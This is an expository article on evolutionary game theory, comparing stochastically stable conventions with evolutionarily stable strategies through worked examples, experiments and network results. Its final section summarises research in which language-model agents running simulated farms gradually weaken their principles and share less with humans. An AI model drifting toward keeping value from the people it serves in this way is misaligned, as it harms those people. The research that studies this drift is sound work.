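A purely purposeful model does not fit either, because people sometimes abandoned their own favourite. It also implies that, if deviations were frequent enough, the two groups should often have split, each choosing its own favourite. Lim and Neary report that this did not happen to the extent predicted.

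They also reject logit choice. By their estimates, people deviated less when the best reply paid more, but the alternative's payoff had no clear effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the effect of the best reply's payoff was clear only in the third version of the game. Also, as long as a person's best reply stays the same, the two payoffs always change together, because both depend only on how many others choose a. The data can separate their effects only through comparisons between groups or between best replies, where people's preference for their own side also matters.

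Play converged on b in the first version and on a in the other two, which are the stochastically stable outcomes under uniform errors. Logit errors predict two of the three correctly and purposeful errors only one, although both describe individual mistakes in more detail. This is at most a hint, because 200 rounds are far from an unlimited run, and Lim and Neary stress that no experiment can directly test a prediction about infinite time.

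*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) reports a similar game in which people interacted only with their neighbours in a network. Best replies made up 96% of decisions. Unlike Lim and Neary, Mäs and Nax found that deviations were less frequent when they cost more, as logit choice implies. They also found signs of trial and error, lasting differences between individuals, and little sign that one person's errors clustered in time. According to Hwang and colleagues, Mäs and Nax's participants deviated less when the best reply was the option they preferred, as Lim and Neary's did.

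Differences in experimental design may explain some of the disagreement. Mäs and Nax's participants knew neither the network nor other people's payoffs, so they had more reason to learn by trial and error and less chance to signal to their own side. Lim and Neary add that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six payoff levels, compared with forty for each group in their own experiment, which makes it harder to detect how errors depend on the payoff lost.

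Error rates depended on the state in both experiments, so a uniform rate does not describe behaviour accurately. Neither experiment shows whether the differences grow without limit as errors become rarer, as Bergin and Lipman's reversal requires. If one side errs ten times as often as the other at every noise level, this does not change the outcome selected in the limit, but a factor of ten can matter a great deal at the 4 to 11% error rates in these experiments.

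Later work suggests that the amount of error also depends on the setting. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, people make small computational errors when they judge what the options are worth, and how often they coordinate depends on the range of games they have been facing. The researchers attribute about half of the noise in strategic behaviour to such errors. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants settled on the convention that paid most, even though it was not risk dominant. Their reactions when somebody deviated from an established convention also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk dominant one. The number of errors it takes to upset a convention depends partly on those reactions.

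## How long the long run takes

The more simultaneous experiments it takes to upset a convention, the longer the convention tends to last. If it takes k experiments, the average wait is roughly a constant divided by εᵏ, where ε is the probability that a player experiments. Making experiments rarer therefore sharpens the long-run prediction, but the population takes longer to reach the predicted outcome.

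Adding people lengthens the wait even more. Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated the wait for a game in which the better convention has a payoff of 2, the worse one has a payoff of 1, and each person switches to the other strategy one time in ten. The dormitory's coin tosses at ε = 0.2 produce the same switching rate.

| People | Flips needed to leave the worse convention | Average wait | Flips needed to leave the better convention | Average wait |
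|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 periods | 7 | about 10⁵ periods |
| 20 | 7 | 420 periods | 14 | about 5 × 10⁹ periods |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 periods | 27 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ periods |

About a tenth of the population flips in a typical period, but leaving the worse convention requires about a third to flip in the same period. The share that flips is that far above its average much less often in a large population than in a small one. Going from 20 people to 40 therefore makes the wait about 130 times longer, although the required share stays about the same.

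In Theorem 6, Kandori and his co-authors also consider what an outside observer will see. In the dormitory, this depends on when the observer arrives. If 40 students start on B, the chance that they are still on B after t terms is about e^(−t/54,000). After 1,000 terms the chance is 98%, so the observer will almost certainly see whichever system the students started with. By 250,000 terms it has fallen to 1%, and the observer will almost certainly see A. An observer who knows the students' payoffs but not the age of the dormitory cannot tell which case applies.

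Keyboard layouts are also conventions, because typists, teachers and manufacturers all gain from sharing one. Suppose a new layout has twice the payoff of the current one, and 1,000 typists each respond to what all the others use. At the same flip rate of one in ten, the average wait for 334 of them to try the new layout at once is about 10⁸⁹ periods, so nobody will ever observe the long-run outcome in such a population. In an office of ten people who choose a layout among themselves, the average wait is 78 periods.

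### How a few neighbours spread a convention

The office changes faster because only a few people have to experiment at the same time. A large population can have the same advantage if each person responds only to a few others. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, whereas evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

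Suppose the students live along a circular corridor and share files only with the students next door. They reconsider one at a time, each about once a term. A student with one neighbour on A and one on B gets 2 from using A and 1 from using B, so one neighbour on A is enough to make A the best reply. The table shows what happens in eight neighbouring rooms.

| Rooms | What has just happened |
|---|---|
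| B B B B B B B B | Everyone is content with B |
| B B B A B B B B | The fourth student picks A by mistake |
| B B B A A B B B | The fifth student reconsiders, sees a neighbour on A, and switches |
| B B A A A B B B | The third student does the same |
| B B A A A A B B | So does the sixth |

Only the first move was a mistake. One time in three it fails to spread, because the fourth student reconsiders before either neighbour does and returns to B. Once two adjacent students use A, neither wants to go back, whatever the rest of the corridor does, because each has a neighbour on A. The block then grows at both ends by about one student per term. A block of B users among A users shrinks, because the student at each end has a neighbour on A. To upset the A convention, at least half the students in the corridor have to make mistakes, because every adjacent pair of A users must be broken up.

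In a long corridor, new footholds keep appearing in different places and grow in parallel. After t terms, the number of footholds per student is roughly proportional to ε × t, and each has spread over a number of rooms proportional to t, so the share of the corridor they cover grows like ε × t². The wait until half the students use A therefore grows like 1/√ε, regardless of the corridor's length. It is about ten terms if one choice in 100 is a mistake, and about 100 terms if one in 10,000 is. If 40 students all responded to the head count at once, the wait would be about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ terms at a mistake rate of one in 100.

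Ellison's proof, as described in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016), considers one short stretch of the ring in the worst case, where nobody outside it ever uses the risk dominant strategy. Even then, everyone in the stretch is likely to be using that strategy after some fixed number of periods. The whole ring consists of such stretches, and adoption in one can only speed up adoption in the others.

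### Which networks allow this

Change can be slow even when each person has few neighbours. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, found that how long it takes depends on how the neighbourhoods fit together. They start from a grid on which a person adopts a new behaviour if at least two of their four neighbours have adopted it. The dormitory's payoffs give the same rule, because adopting is the better choice when more than a third of a person's neighbours have adopted, which with four neighbours means at least two.

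Without mistakes, a block of adopters on the grid never grows beyond the smallest rectangle that contains it. But if someone next to one side of the rectangle adopts by mistake, the people on either side of that person have two adopting neighbours, one in the block and one beside them. They adopt too, and the rest of the row follows in the same way.

Mistakes can also shrink the block. If the middle person in a row of three drops out, each end person has only one adopting neighbour left and may drop out too. Removing a row of four takes two mistakes. Under uniform mistakes, a four-by-four block therefore survives any single mistake, and a single mistake can enlarge it. Physicists call this nucleation. Montanari and Saberi emphasise that the size at which a block tends to grow is constant, so a larger grid only has more places for one to form.

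Now suppose each person still has four neighbours, but they are picked at random from the whole population. A person's neighbours are then rarely neighbours of each other. An outsider almost never has two neighbours inside a small cluster of adopters, and adopters at the cluster's edge have only one, so they switch back. Small clusters die out, and the population changes only after a sizeable share of it makes mistakes.

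Montanari and Saberi measure the difficulty by the height of a barrier, Γ. With logit choice, the wait is roughly e^(2βΓ), where β is higher when people make fewer mistakes. Their results for a network of n people are:

| Network | Barrier as n grows |
|---|---|
| Links only between people who are close together in space | Stays bounded |
| The same plus random long-distance links, which become rare quickly with distance | Grows at least like log n / log log n |
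| The same plus random long-distance links, common at any distance | Grows in proportion to n |
| The same number of neighbours for everyone, chosen at random | Grows in proportion to n |

The last three results assume that the risk dominant strategy's advantage is not too large. In the second network, change spreads through most of the population much as it does on a grid, but small, tightly connected groups hold out at the end. Each person can have four neighbours in either a grid or a random network, so the number of contacts alone does not predict how fast a convention will change.

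### Noisier choices and smaller samples

Local contact can shorten the wait, but Kreindler and Young (2013) showed in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* that change can also be fast when everybody responds to the whole population, provided that people choose noisily enough.

In the dormitory example with a very large population and logit choice, suppose that someone who reconsiders picks A 5% of the time when nobody uses it. Under logit choice, people make a mistake more often when they lose less by it, so the chance of picking A rises to 11.3% when 10% of the population uses A and 13.7% when 12.5% does. The chance stays above the current share all the way to one half, so the share keeps rising and reaches one half after about 13 terms, however large the population is. No group of people has to err together, because with this much noise the population no longer settles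 at the worse convention.

If people pick A only 1% of the time when nobody uses it, the share rises to about 1.2% and stops. It would keep rising on its own only if chance pushed it past 25%, which for 1,000 students takes more than 10⁷⁰ terms on average. Above an initial error rate of about 4.3%, the share keeps rising without help from chance. A modest difference in noise can decide whether the long-run prediction is useful, and an analyst who only takes ε to zero will miss this.

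The original model lacks this benefit at ordinary error rates. If people err at a constant rate of 10%, the share of A users stays close to 10% until a third of the population happens to err at the same time. Ellison and colleagues note that this wait grows exponentially with the size of the population.

Small samples help A spread in a different way. Suppose each student looks at two random people and uses A if at least one of them does, which is the best response to that sample. If a share x of the population uses A, the chance of seeing at least one A user is 2x − x², which is above x whenever x is between zero and one. A then spreads from a tiny minority without any mistakes, going from 1% to 50% in about five terms. With samples of four, a student needs to see two A users, and A spreads by itself only from about 23%, which is still below the one third needed when students see everyone.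 Arieli and Young cite a general result of this kind by Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, which applies when enough people draw small samples.

An example from Ellison and colleagues combines the mechanisms. People stand on a circle and play the dormitory game, each time responding to their two neighbours plus two people picked at random from the whole population. Without errors, small clusters of A users shrink from their edges, since an edge member usually sees only one A user in four. But if people err more than 6.5% of the time, the expected share of A users rises in every state until it reaches 1 − 1.5ε, which is about 90% when the error rate ε is 6.5%. The proof splits the range of shares into three parts and finds the arrangement least favourable to A in each. When A is rare, its users are scattered and have no A neighbours in the worst case, while the worst case when A is common is a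 single cluster.

Under their definition, convergence is fast if, as the population grows, the average time to reach the target stays bounded and the chance of drifting away from it within any fixed time goes to zero. Without the second condition, a population that merely passed through the target would count as having converged.

Real networks are often unknown or changing, so results for particular shapes are hard to apply. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, therefore looked for conditions that guarantee fast change in any network. For each share of adopters up to one half, they found a lower bound on the expected rise in adoption by assuming the least favourable arrangement of adopters among people's neighbours. If the bound is positive for all these shares, adoption tends to rise on every network.

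With logit choice and an initial error rate of at least 5%, a payoff gain above 83% is enough for fast adoption when everyone has the same number of neighbours. The dormitory example meets this condition because A's payoff is 100% higher than B's. With a gain of at least 150%, half the population adopts within 80 revision periods on average in any network without isolated people. A revision period is the time in which each person reconsiders once on average. These are upper limits, and adoption can be much faster in clustered networks. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* later extended the approach to one-way links, very unequal numbers of contacts, and several competing innovations.

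*Noisy Convention Selection with Local Interaction* simulated populations with local contact and noisy choice. The wait for a change of convention fell considerably and was not always longer in larger populations. How quickly the whole population changed depended mainly on how soon the first subgroup switched.

### Which limit comes first

The long-run forecast can depend on the order in which the population size goes to infinity, the error rate goes to zero, and time goes to infinity.

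Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, first fix a length of time and let the population size N grow. People reconsider their strategies one at a time, and how often each person does so doesn't depend on N. Averaging over the possible switches gives differential equations, whose solution is a smooth path for the share of people playing each strategy. Benaïm and Weibull prove that when N is large enough, the probability that the actual shares are ever more than δ from this path during the period is at most a constant times e^(−cδ²N), for some positive c. Keeping the same bound with half the δ therefore needs about four times as many people.

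If the path leads into a basin of attraction, the population almost certainly follows it there. It then stays near the resting point, or the cycle, for a time that grows exponentially with N. For example, the smooth path describes the 1,000 students with a 1% initial error rate well over any realistic period, and it levels off with about 1.2% of them using A. Over an unlimited period, however, they spend almost all their time using A.

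The proof requires the chance of switching strategies to change gradually as the population shares change. Logit choice and many imitation rules satisfy this condition, but exact best reply does not, because the chance of switching jumps at the threshold.

If the time is unlimited, the other two quantities remain, the error rate and the population size. The dormitory game shows why Sandholm found that their order does not matter for noisy best replies. If students reconsider one at a time and err at a constant rate ε, the ratio of time spent on A's side to time spent on B's side is about

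((1 − ε)/ε)^(N/3).

With 30 students and an error rate of 10%, the ratio is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Making errors rarer raises the base and adding students raises the exponent, so either change pushes the ratio towards infinity. Both changes therefore give the same result for where the population spends its time, but they also lengthen the wait.

The two orders can lead to different results when players imitate, as they did for the Hawks and Doves, because an all-Dove population cannot change until a mutant appears. This conflict does not arise when players choose best replies, because a Dove can switch to Hawk without having a Hawk to copy.

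In games with more players and strategies, a large population may take very long to get near any equilibrium. Arieli and Young constructed a weakly acyclic game for three populations, with only eight strategies in total, in which this wait grows exponentially with population size. When people's delays in switching are independent, they average out, and a large population follows a smooth path that may never reach an equilibrium. Shocks that delay a whole group at once can limit the wait, because one group can finish its move while another stands still, so the populations can follow a path of better replies one step at a time.

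### Comparing the wait with the life of the institution

A reader who meets a prediction based on stochastic stability can test whether it matters in practice with a short calculation:

1. Find out whom each person responds to. If it is a small circle, use the size of that circle, and check whether the circles overlap as they do along a corridor.
2. Count the people in the group, n, and the experiments needed to leave the present convention, k.
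3. Estimate the chance e that a person departs from the best reply at any one time. The average wait is at most about 1 / (C(n,k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ) rounds, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. This works when e is well below k/n.
4. Multiply by the time between rounds and compare the result with how long the institution is likely to last.

For ten students, four experiments and an e of 0.1, this gives about 90 terms. The exact figure is 78, because more than four students sometimes experiment together. At two terms a year, that is 39 years. If the building lasts 60 years, the chance that the students leave B in that time is about 79%.

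The estimate of e deserves the most care. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the average wait rises to about 485 years and the chance of a change within 60 years falls to 12%. Shocks that hit everybody at once can shorten the wait, so their frequency matters too. For the 1,000 typists, the exact rate of independent errors hardly matters. Even if a quarter of them chose the wrong layout at any given time, the average wait for a change would be hundreds of millions of periods.

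## How this differs from Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability

The long-run forecast favours the new keyboard layout, but the thousand typists will keep their old one for longer than anyone will observe. Over shorter times, what matters is whether a population recovers from small disturbances, and biologists had a test for that well before anyone counted experiments. Cressman and Apaloo (2016) quote Maynard Smith's version, in which no mutant strategy can invade under natural selection once everybody uses an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

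### Two payoff conditions and a barrier

Let u(x, y) be the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y, where either may be a mixture, such as tossing a coin between Hawk and Dove. As Sandholm (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, x is an ESS if it meets two conditions against every other strategy y:

- Equilibrium condition: u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x), so y does no better against x than x does.
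- Tie condition: if u(x, x) = u(y, x), then u(x, y) > u(y, y), so x does better against y than y does against itself.

Suppose a share m of a very large population switches from x to y. Users of x then earn (1 − m) × u(x, x) + m × u(x, y), and users of y earn (1 − m) × u(y, x) + m × u(y, y). When m is small, nearly all meetings are with users of x, so the equilibrium condition, which compares payoffs against x, determines who earns more. Meetings with users of y matter only if the two strategies earn the same against x.

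In a strict equilibrium, any deviation earns strictly less, so the strategy played in any convention is an ESS. In the stag hunt, a player facing hare earns 3 with hare and 0 with stag. A player facing stag earns 4 with stag and 3 with hare, so both strategies are ESSs.

We need the tie condition to show that the coin toss is evolutionarily stable in the Hawk–Dove game, because Hawks and Doves both earn 0.5 against coin-tossers, the same as coin-tossers earn against each other. Against a Hawk, a coin-tosser loses 0.5 on average and another Hawk loses 1. Against a Dove, a coin-tosser earns 1.5 on average and another Dove earns 1. So coin-tossers do better than either kind of mutant.

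The invasion barrier is the share of mutants at which the mutants start to earn as much as the rest. For a strict equilibrium x and a mutant y that does best against itself, it is

[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] / [u(x, x) − u(y, x) + u(y, y) − u(x, y)].

In a large population, 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 of the players must experiment at once to upset the hare convention, and 1/4 to upset the stag convention. These shares are the conventions' barriers. An ESS only needs a barrier above zero, so both conventions qualify. In a two-strategy game, uniform experiments select the convention with the higher barrier.

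With three strategies, comparing invasion barriers can give the wrong answer. In Young's three-strategy game, all three conventions are ESSs, and their barriers against the most dangerous mutant are 1/8, 2/5 and 4/7. Convention 3 has the highest barrier, but rare experiments select convention 2. An invasion in Maynard Smith's sense succeeds only if the invaders earn more than the residents, whereas people who experiment with strategy 1 can upset convention 3 while earning less than everyone else.

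### Strategies, states and the replicator dynamic

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a rule that every individual follows, such as "toss a coin between Hawk and Dove". An evolutionarily stable state is instead a population composition, such as half Hawks and half Doves, that selection restores after a small disturbance. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, note that the same mathematics fits both readings, and they apply the ESS definition to states.

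They also provided the process that the payoff conditions leave out. Suppose each individual always plays one pure strategy, has offspring that do the same, and reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, then

growth rate of xᵢ = (payoff of strategy i) − (average payoff in the population).

Taylor and Jonker proved that, under the replicator dynamic, a population close to an ESS returns to it if the ESS meets a mild regularity condition. Among other things, strategies missing from the ESS mixture must earn strictly less than those in it. Hofbauer and colleagues (1979) showed that the result holds without the condition.

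The sum Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ, where p is the ESS mixture, shows why. It is highest when the population state is p. Each ln xᵢ changes at the growth rate of xᵢ, so the sum rises whenever p would earn more than the population's current average. Near an ESS, p always would, because the population there is mostly p with a few mutants. The sum therefore keeps rising until the population reaches p.

The reverse does not hold, because a state can be stable under the replicator dynamic without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give this example:

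| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Play 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When 43% of the population plays strategy 1, 31% plays 2 and 26% plays 3, all three strategies earn 2.46. If a small group then enters in which 51% play strategy 1 and 49% play strategy 2, its members average 2.26 against each other, while the residents average 2.24 against them. The mixture therefore fails the tie condition, which requires the residents to earn more against the entrants than the entrants earn against each other.

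But the mix of strategies within the group changes, because strategy 2 earns 3.06 against the group's members and strategy 1 only 1.51, so those who play 2 multiply much faster. The population moves sideways and spirals back to where it started. The invaders could keep their advantage only if the successful ones shared some of their gains with the others. Taylor and Jonker conclude that an ESS also resists groups that share in this way, whereas a state that is merely stable under the dynamic may not.

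In a two-strategy game, a strategy's share of the population can only rise or fall, so the payoff conditions and the replicator dynamic identify the same stable states. But Taylor and Jonker found that an ESS can be unstable when generations are discrete, because the population overshoots it, as the ten Hawks and Doves do when they all switch at once.

### The two concepts side by side

| | Evolutionarily stable strategy | Stochastically stable state |
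|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | One small group of mutants, once | Every person may experiment, in every period |
| Population | Infinite | Finite |
| What the analyst needs | The payoffs | The payoffs, the adjustment rule and the chances of experiments |
| Question | Does the population recover from a small invasion? | Where does the population spend its time in the long run? |
| Existence | Some games have none | At least one, for any finite process with uniform experiments |

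Foster and Young made the criticism in the first row in 1990. Suppose all twenty hunters hunt stag, and one hunter reconsiders per day. On Monday three of them switch to hare by mistake. On Tuesday one of the three goes back to stag, but three others make the same mistake. That leaves 15 stag hunters, and hunting hare now gives the higher payoff. Each shock involved 15% of the hunters, below the 25% barrier, and the population would have recovered from either one alone.

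Population size matters because errors average out in large populations. If each member of an infinite population errs independently with probability 0.1, exactly a tenth of the population errs in every period, so errors never cross a barrier of one quarter. In a population of twenty hunters with the same error rate, five sometimes err at once, which is enough to cross it.

Under uniform experiments, at least one stochastically stable state always exists. Every transition probability is a polynomial in ε, so the tree sums are too, and the share of time spent in each state is a ratio of these polynomials. Because each share stays between 0 and 1, it has a limit as ε goes to zero. The limits add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive.

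The terms vary between authors. Sandholm also calls a state stochastically stable if it keeps positive weight as the population grows to infinity, rather than as the noise goes to zero. *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (Kroumi, 2026) uses a similar name for a different property, that a strategy in an infinite population resists rare mutants when payoffs vary randomly from one generation to the next.

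### Four games

The table assumes that people play best replies and that experiments are rare and uniform. In the Hawk–Dove and Rock–Paper–Scissors rows, everybody replies at the same time.

| Game | ESS | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag, and also hare | Everyone hunts hare |
| Hawk–Dove | Half Hawk, half Dove | Alternating between all Hawk and all Dove |
| Rock–Paper–Scissors, with losses larger than wins | None | A third of the time on each strategy |
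| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Everyone defects |

The stag hunt has two ESSs, so the ESS conditions cannot predict which one a population will use. Counting experiments gives one answer.

In the Hawk–Dove game, the only ESS, an even split of Hawks and Doves, can fail to be the long-run outcome. That outcome depends on how fast players react, which the ESS payoff conditions do not include. If the ten players reconsider one at a time, each comparing what Hawks and Doves currently earn, they stay near six Hawks. In larger groups, the balance point is closer to an even split.

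Rock–Paper–Scissors can have no ESS. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. No pure strategy is an equilibrium, because another strategy beats it. The only equilibrium is to play each strategy a third of the time. Against Rock, this mixture earns (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, while Rock earns 0 against itself, so Rock mutants can invade. If a win gives 2 and a loss gives −1, the mixture earns +1/3 against Rock and is an ESS. When wins and losses are equal in size, the mixture and the mutant tie, and Sandholm describes the mixture as only neutrally stable. In all three cases, a population whose members all switch to the best reply at once cycles through the three strategies.

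In the prisoner's dilemma the two concepts agree, because defecting is the best reply to every strategy. Defection is the only ESS, and all-defect is the only recurrent class.

Even this agreement depends on players choosing best replies. Suppose ten people imitate each other by the Moran process and play the prisoner's dilemma once per meeting, with Skyrms's payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector against 1 for the cooperator. A single cooperator then takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.003, and a single defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.34. As mutants become rare, the group spends about 0.8% of its time with everybody cooperating. Because this share is positive, universal cooperation is stochastically stable by definition, although it is not an equilibrium.

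### Why stochastically stable states are not a subset of ESSs

In coordination games such as the stag hunt, stochastic stability fits its common description as a refinement of evolutionary stability that picks out the most robust ESSs. If best replies always lead to a convention, every stochastically stable state is a convention, and the strategy played in each convention is an ESS.

In other games, the stochastically stable states do not match the ESSs. When ten players in Hawk–Dove all reply at once, all-Hawk and all-Dove are both stochastically stable, though neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS. Bad Rock–Paper–Scissors has stochastically stable states but no ESS. The two concepts can also disagree because the group is small. In Stegeman and Rhode's game, X's payoff is 1 higher than Y's against either strategy, so X is the only ESS, but a group of five players who compare current payoffs ends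 up all playing Y.

Nor does an ESS have to be stochastically stable, as the stag convention and the Hawk–Dove mixture show, so neither set contains the other.

### What the quick test is good for

The ESS has remained in use for half a century, as Taylor and Jonker predicted in the same paper that showed its limits. They expected researchers to keep it because it is easy to use, extends to games with infinitely many strategies, and requires no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth. They also thought the games biologists studied had enough ESSs to account for what biologists observed. A recent review, *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, still lists only three ingredients: a set of phenotypes, a measure of fitness and a stability condition.

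The definition of an ESS doesn't specify a dynamic process, which is also an advantage when the process is unknown. Sandholm reports that an ESS in which every strategy has a positive share is locally stable under a wide range of dynamics, not only the replicator dynamic. A biologist who knows the payoffs but not the details of inheritance can therefore use the ESS to draw a conclusion that would otherwise take many separate models to establish. Computing a stochastically stable state requires specifying the details first, and a different error rule or speed of adjustment can change the answer.

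Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, accept the ESS concept but object to researchers' habit of writing down a game, finding its ESSs and treating those as the possible outcomes of evolution. Their main example is a game Maynard Smith published in 1991 to illustrate how costly signals can be honest. In the game, an animal that is either needy or healthy can send a costly signal to a relative, who can then give it food.

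Suppose the food adds 0.8 to a needy animal's payoff and 0.4 to a healthy one's, and giving it up lowers the relative's payoff by 0.3. If each animal values the other's payoff half as much as its own, a beggar that gets the food loses 0.15 through its relative's loss. Honest signalling is an ESS if the signal itself lowers the beggar's payoff by between 0.25 and 0.65. If the reduction is smaller, healthy animals gain by pretending to be needy. If it is larger, needy animals do better without the food.

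The game has other equilibria that are not ESSs. In one kind, nobody signals, so the relative behaves the same whether its plan is "never give" or "give only when asked". The two plans therefore earn the same payoff, and this kind of tie rules out an ESS. A population near such an equilibrium still stays near it. In simulations with the replicator dynamic, when the animals' interests conflicted, more starting populations ended up with no signals than with honest ones. If signalling reduces fitness too little to keep signals honest, there can also be a mixed equilibrium in which some healthy animals beg and some relatives ignore begging. Nearby populations spiral in towards it, and it appears to attract considerably more starting populations than the honest ESS does in similar conflicts.

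Huttegger and Zollman expect the problem to be common in games where players move in sequence, because many plans differ only in situations that never arise. They argue that the problem arises because an ESS check covers only what happens close to an equilibrium, and does not show how a population gets there or how large the basin of attraction is. Their objection does not involve noise, so it is independent of Foster and Young's. They acknowledge that their conclusions about which equilibria matter rest on the replicator dynamic, and they leave open what happens in finite or structured populations.

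In games with conventions, an analyst can sensibly use the ESS payoff conditions to find the candidate conventions, then count experiments to choose between them. If best replies can cycle, the analyst has to look for recurrent classes from the start, because an ESS check will not find the cycles.

### An ESS for finite populations

In a finite population, a mutant can take over by luck even when selection is against it at first. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* therefore proposes a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for a population of size N, written ESS_N. A strategy B is ESS_N if, for every other strategy A, a single A-mutant among B-players earns less than they do and has a lower chance of taking over than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/N.

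Suppose strategies A and B are each the best reply to themselves, and A earns more than B once A's share of the population exceeds x*. In a large population where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours A replacing B if x* is below one third.

The rule follows from the Moran formula in the section on imitation. With weak selection, the sum in that formula is smaller than its neutral value if the mutants' payoff advantages, added up over the whole path to a takeover, are positive on balance. The advantage at l mutants appears in N − l of the products, so it counts N − l times. Early disadvantages therefore weigh more than later advantages. In a large population the advantage at share x is proportional to x − x* and has weight 1 − x, and the total is proportional to

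∫₀¹ (1 − x)(x − x*) dx = 1/6 − x*/2,

which is positive when x* is below one third.

In the stag hunt, hare becomes the better choice once a quarter of the population hunts hare, so selection favours a lone hare hunter replacing stag hunters. Stag becomes the better choice only once three quarters hunt stag. Hare is therefore an ESS_N and stag is not, which agrees with the result from counting experiments. In the dormitory, system A becomes the better choice at exactly one third, so with weak selection a single A user is about as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

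The rule for finite populations, ESS_N, does not always single out one convention. In Opolot's game with strategies A and B, it takes 46% of the population to upset convention A and 54% to upset convention B. Both figures are above one third, so both strategies are ESS_N in a large population under weak selection, but rare experimentation selects B.

For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule gives the number of rounds needed for cooperation to get started. Suppose that in each round mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Selection favours tit-for-tat replacing constant defection in a group of four if matches average more than 6.75 rounds, and in a large population if they average more than three. Constant defection is an ordinary ESS in all these cases.

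In small populations, neither ordinary ESS nor ESS_N status implies the other. In one of the paper's examples, B dominates A, but only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17, and only B is in populations of 22 or more. In large populations, every ESS_N is an ordinary ESS, but not every ordinary ESS is an ESS_N.

*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that even a large population cannot always be treated as infinite, because for any finite size there are biologically sensible games in which selection opposes a mutant's initial spread but favours its takeover. Which strategies are stable in a finite population also generally depends on how selection works. The finite-population definition therefore lacks the main convenience of the ESS, which can be applied without choosing a process.

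### A sharing norm that passes one test and fails the other

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models AI agents for which the two concepts give different answers. The agents trade to produce beer, and each decides how much to give to humans and how much to invest in making more agents like itself. Norm enforcers give away a share s and trade only with their own kind, while selfish agents give nothing and trade with anyone. A few selfish mutants among enforcers find almost nobody to trade with and die out, so the norm passes the ESS-style test. But if s is one half, enforcers do better only while selfish agents make up less than one third of the population. With rare, ongoing mutation and N agents, the ratio of time spent all-enforcer to time spent all-selfish is (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹, which is 1 to 512 for ten agents and s of one half.

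Chassang used this result to design "pragmatic" enforcers, who share and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority and otherwise behave selfishly. With equal mutation rates in both directions, they make up the whole population at least half the time for any N. Chassang tested the norms on 100 farms run by a language model. The agents' principles were written in plain English, and the agents revised them after every round. Over 100 rounds, humans received 14% of the beer from agents that simply shared, 27% from norm enforcers and 33% from pragmatic ones. Sharing declined over time in all the groups. Chassang suggests that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In the two-type model, if weakening were ten times as common as recovery, pragmatic enforcers' guaranteed share of the time would fall from one half to one eleventh.
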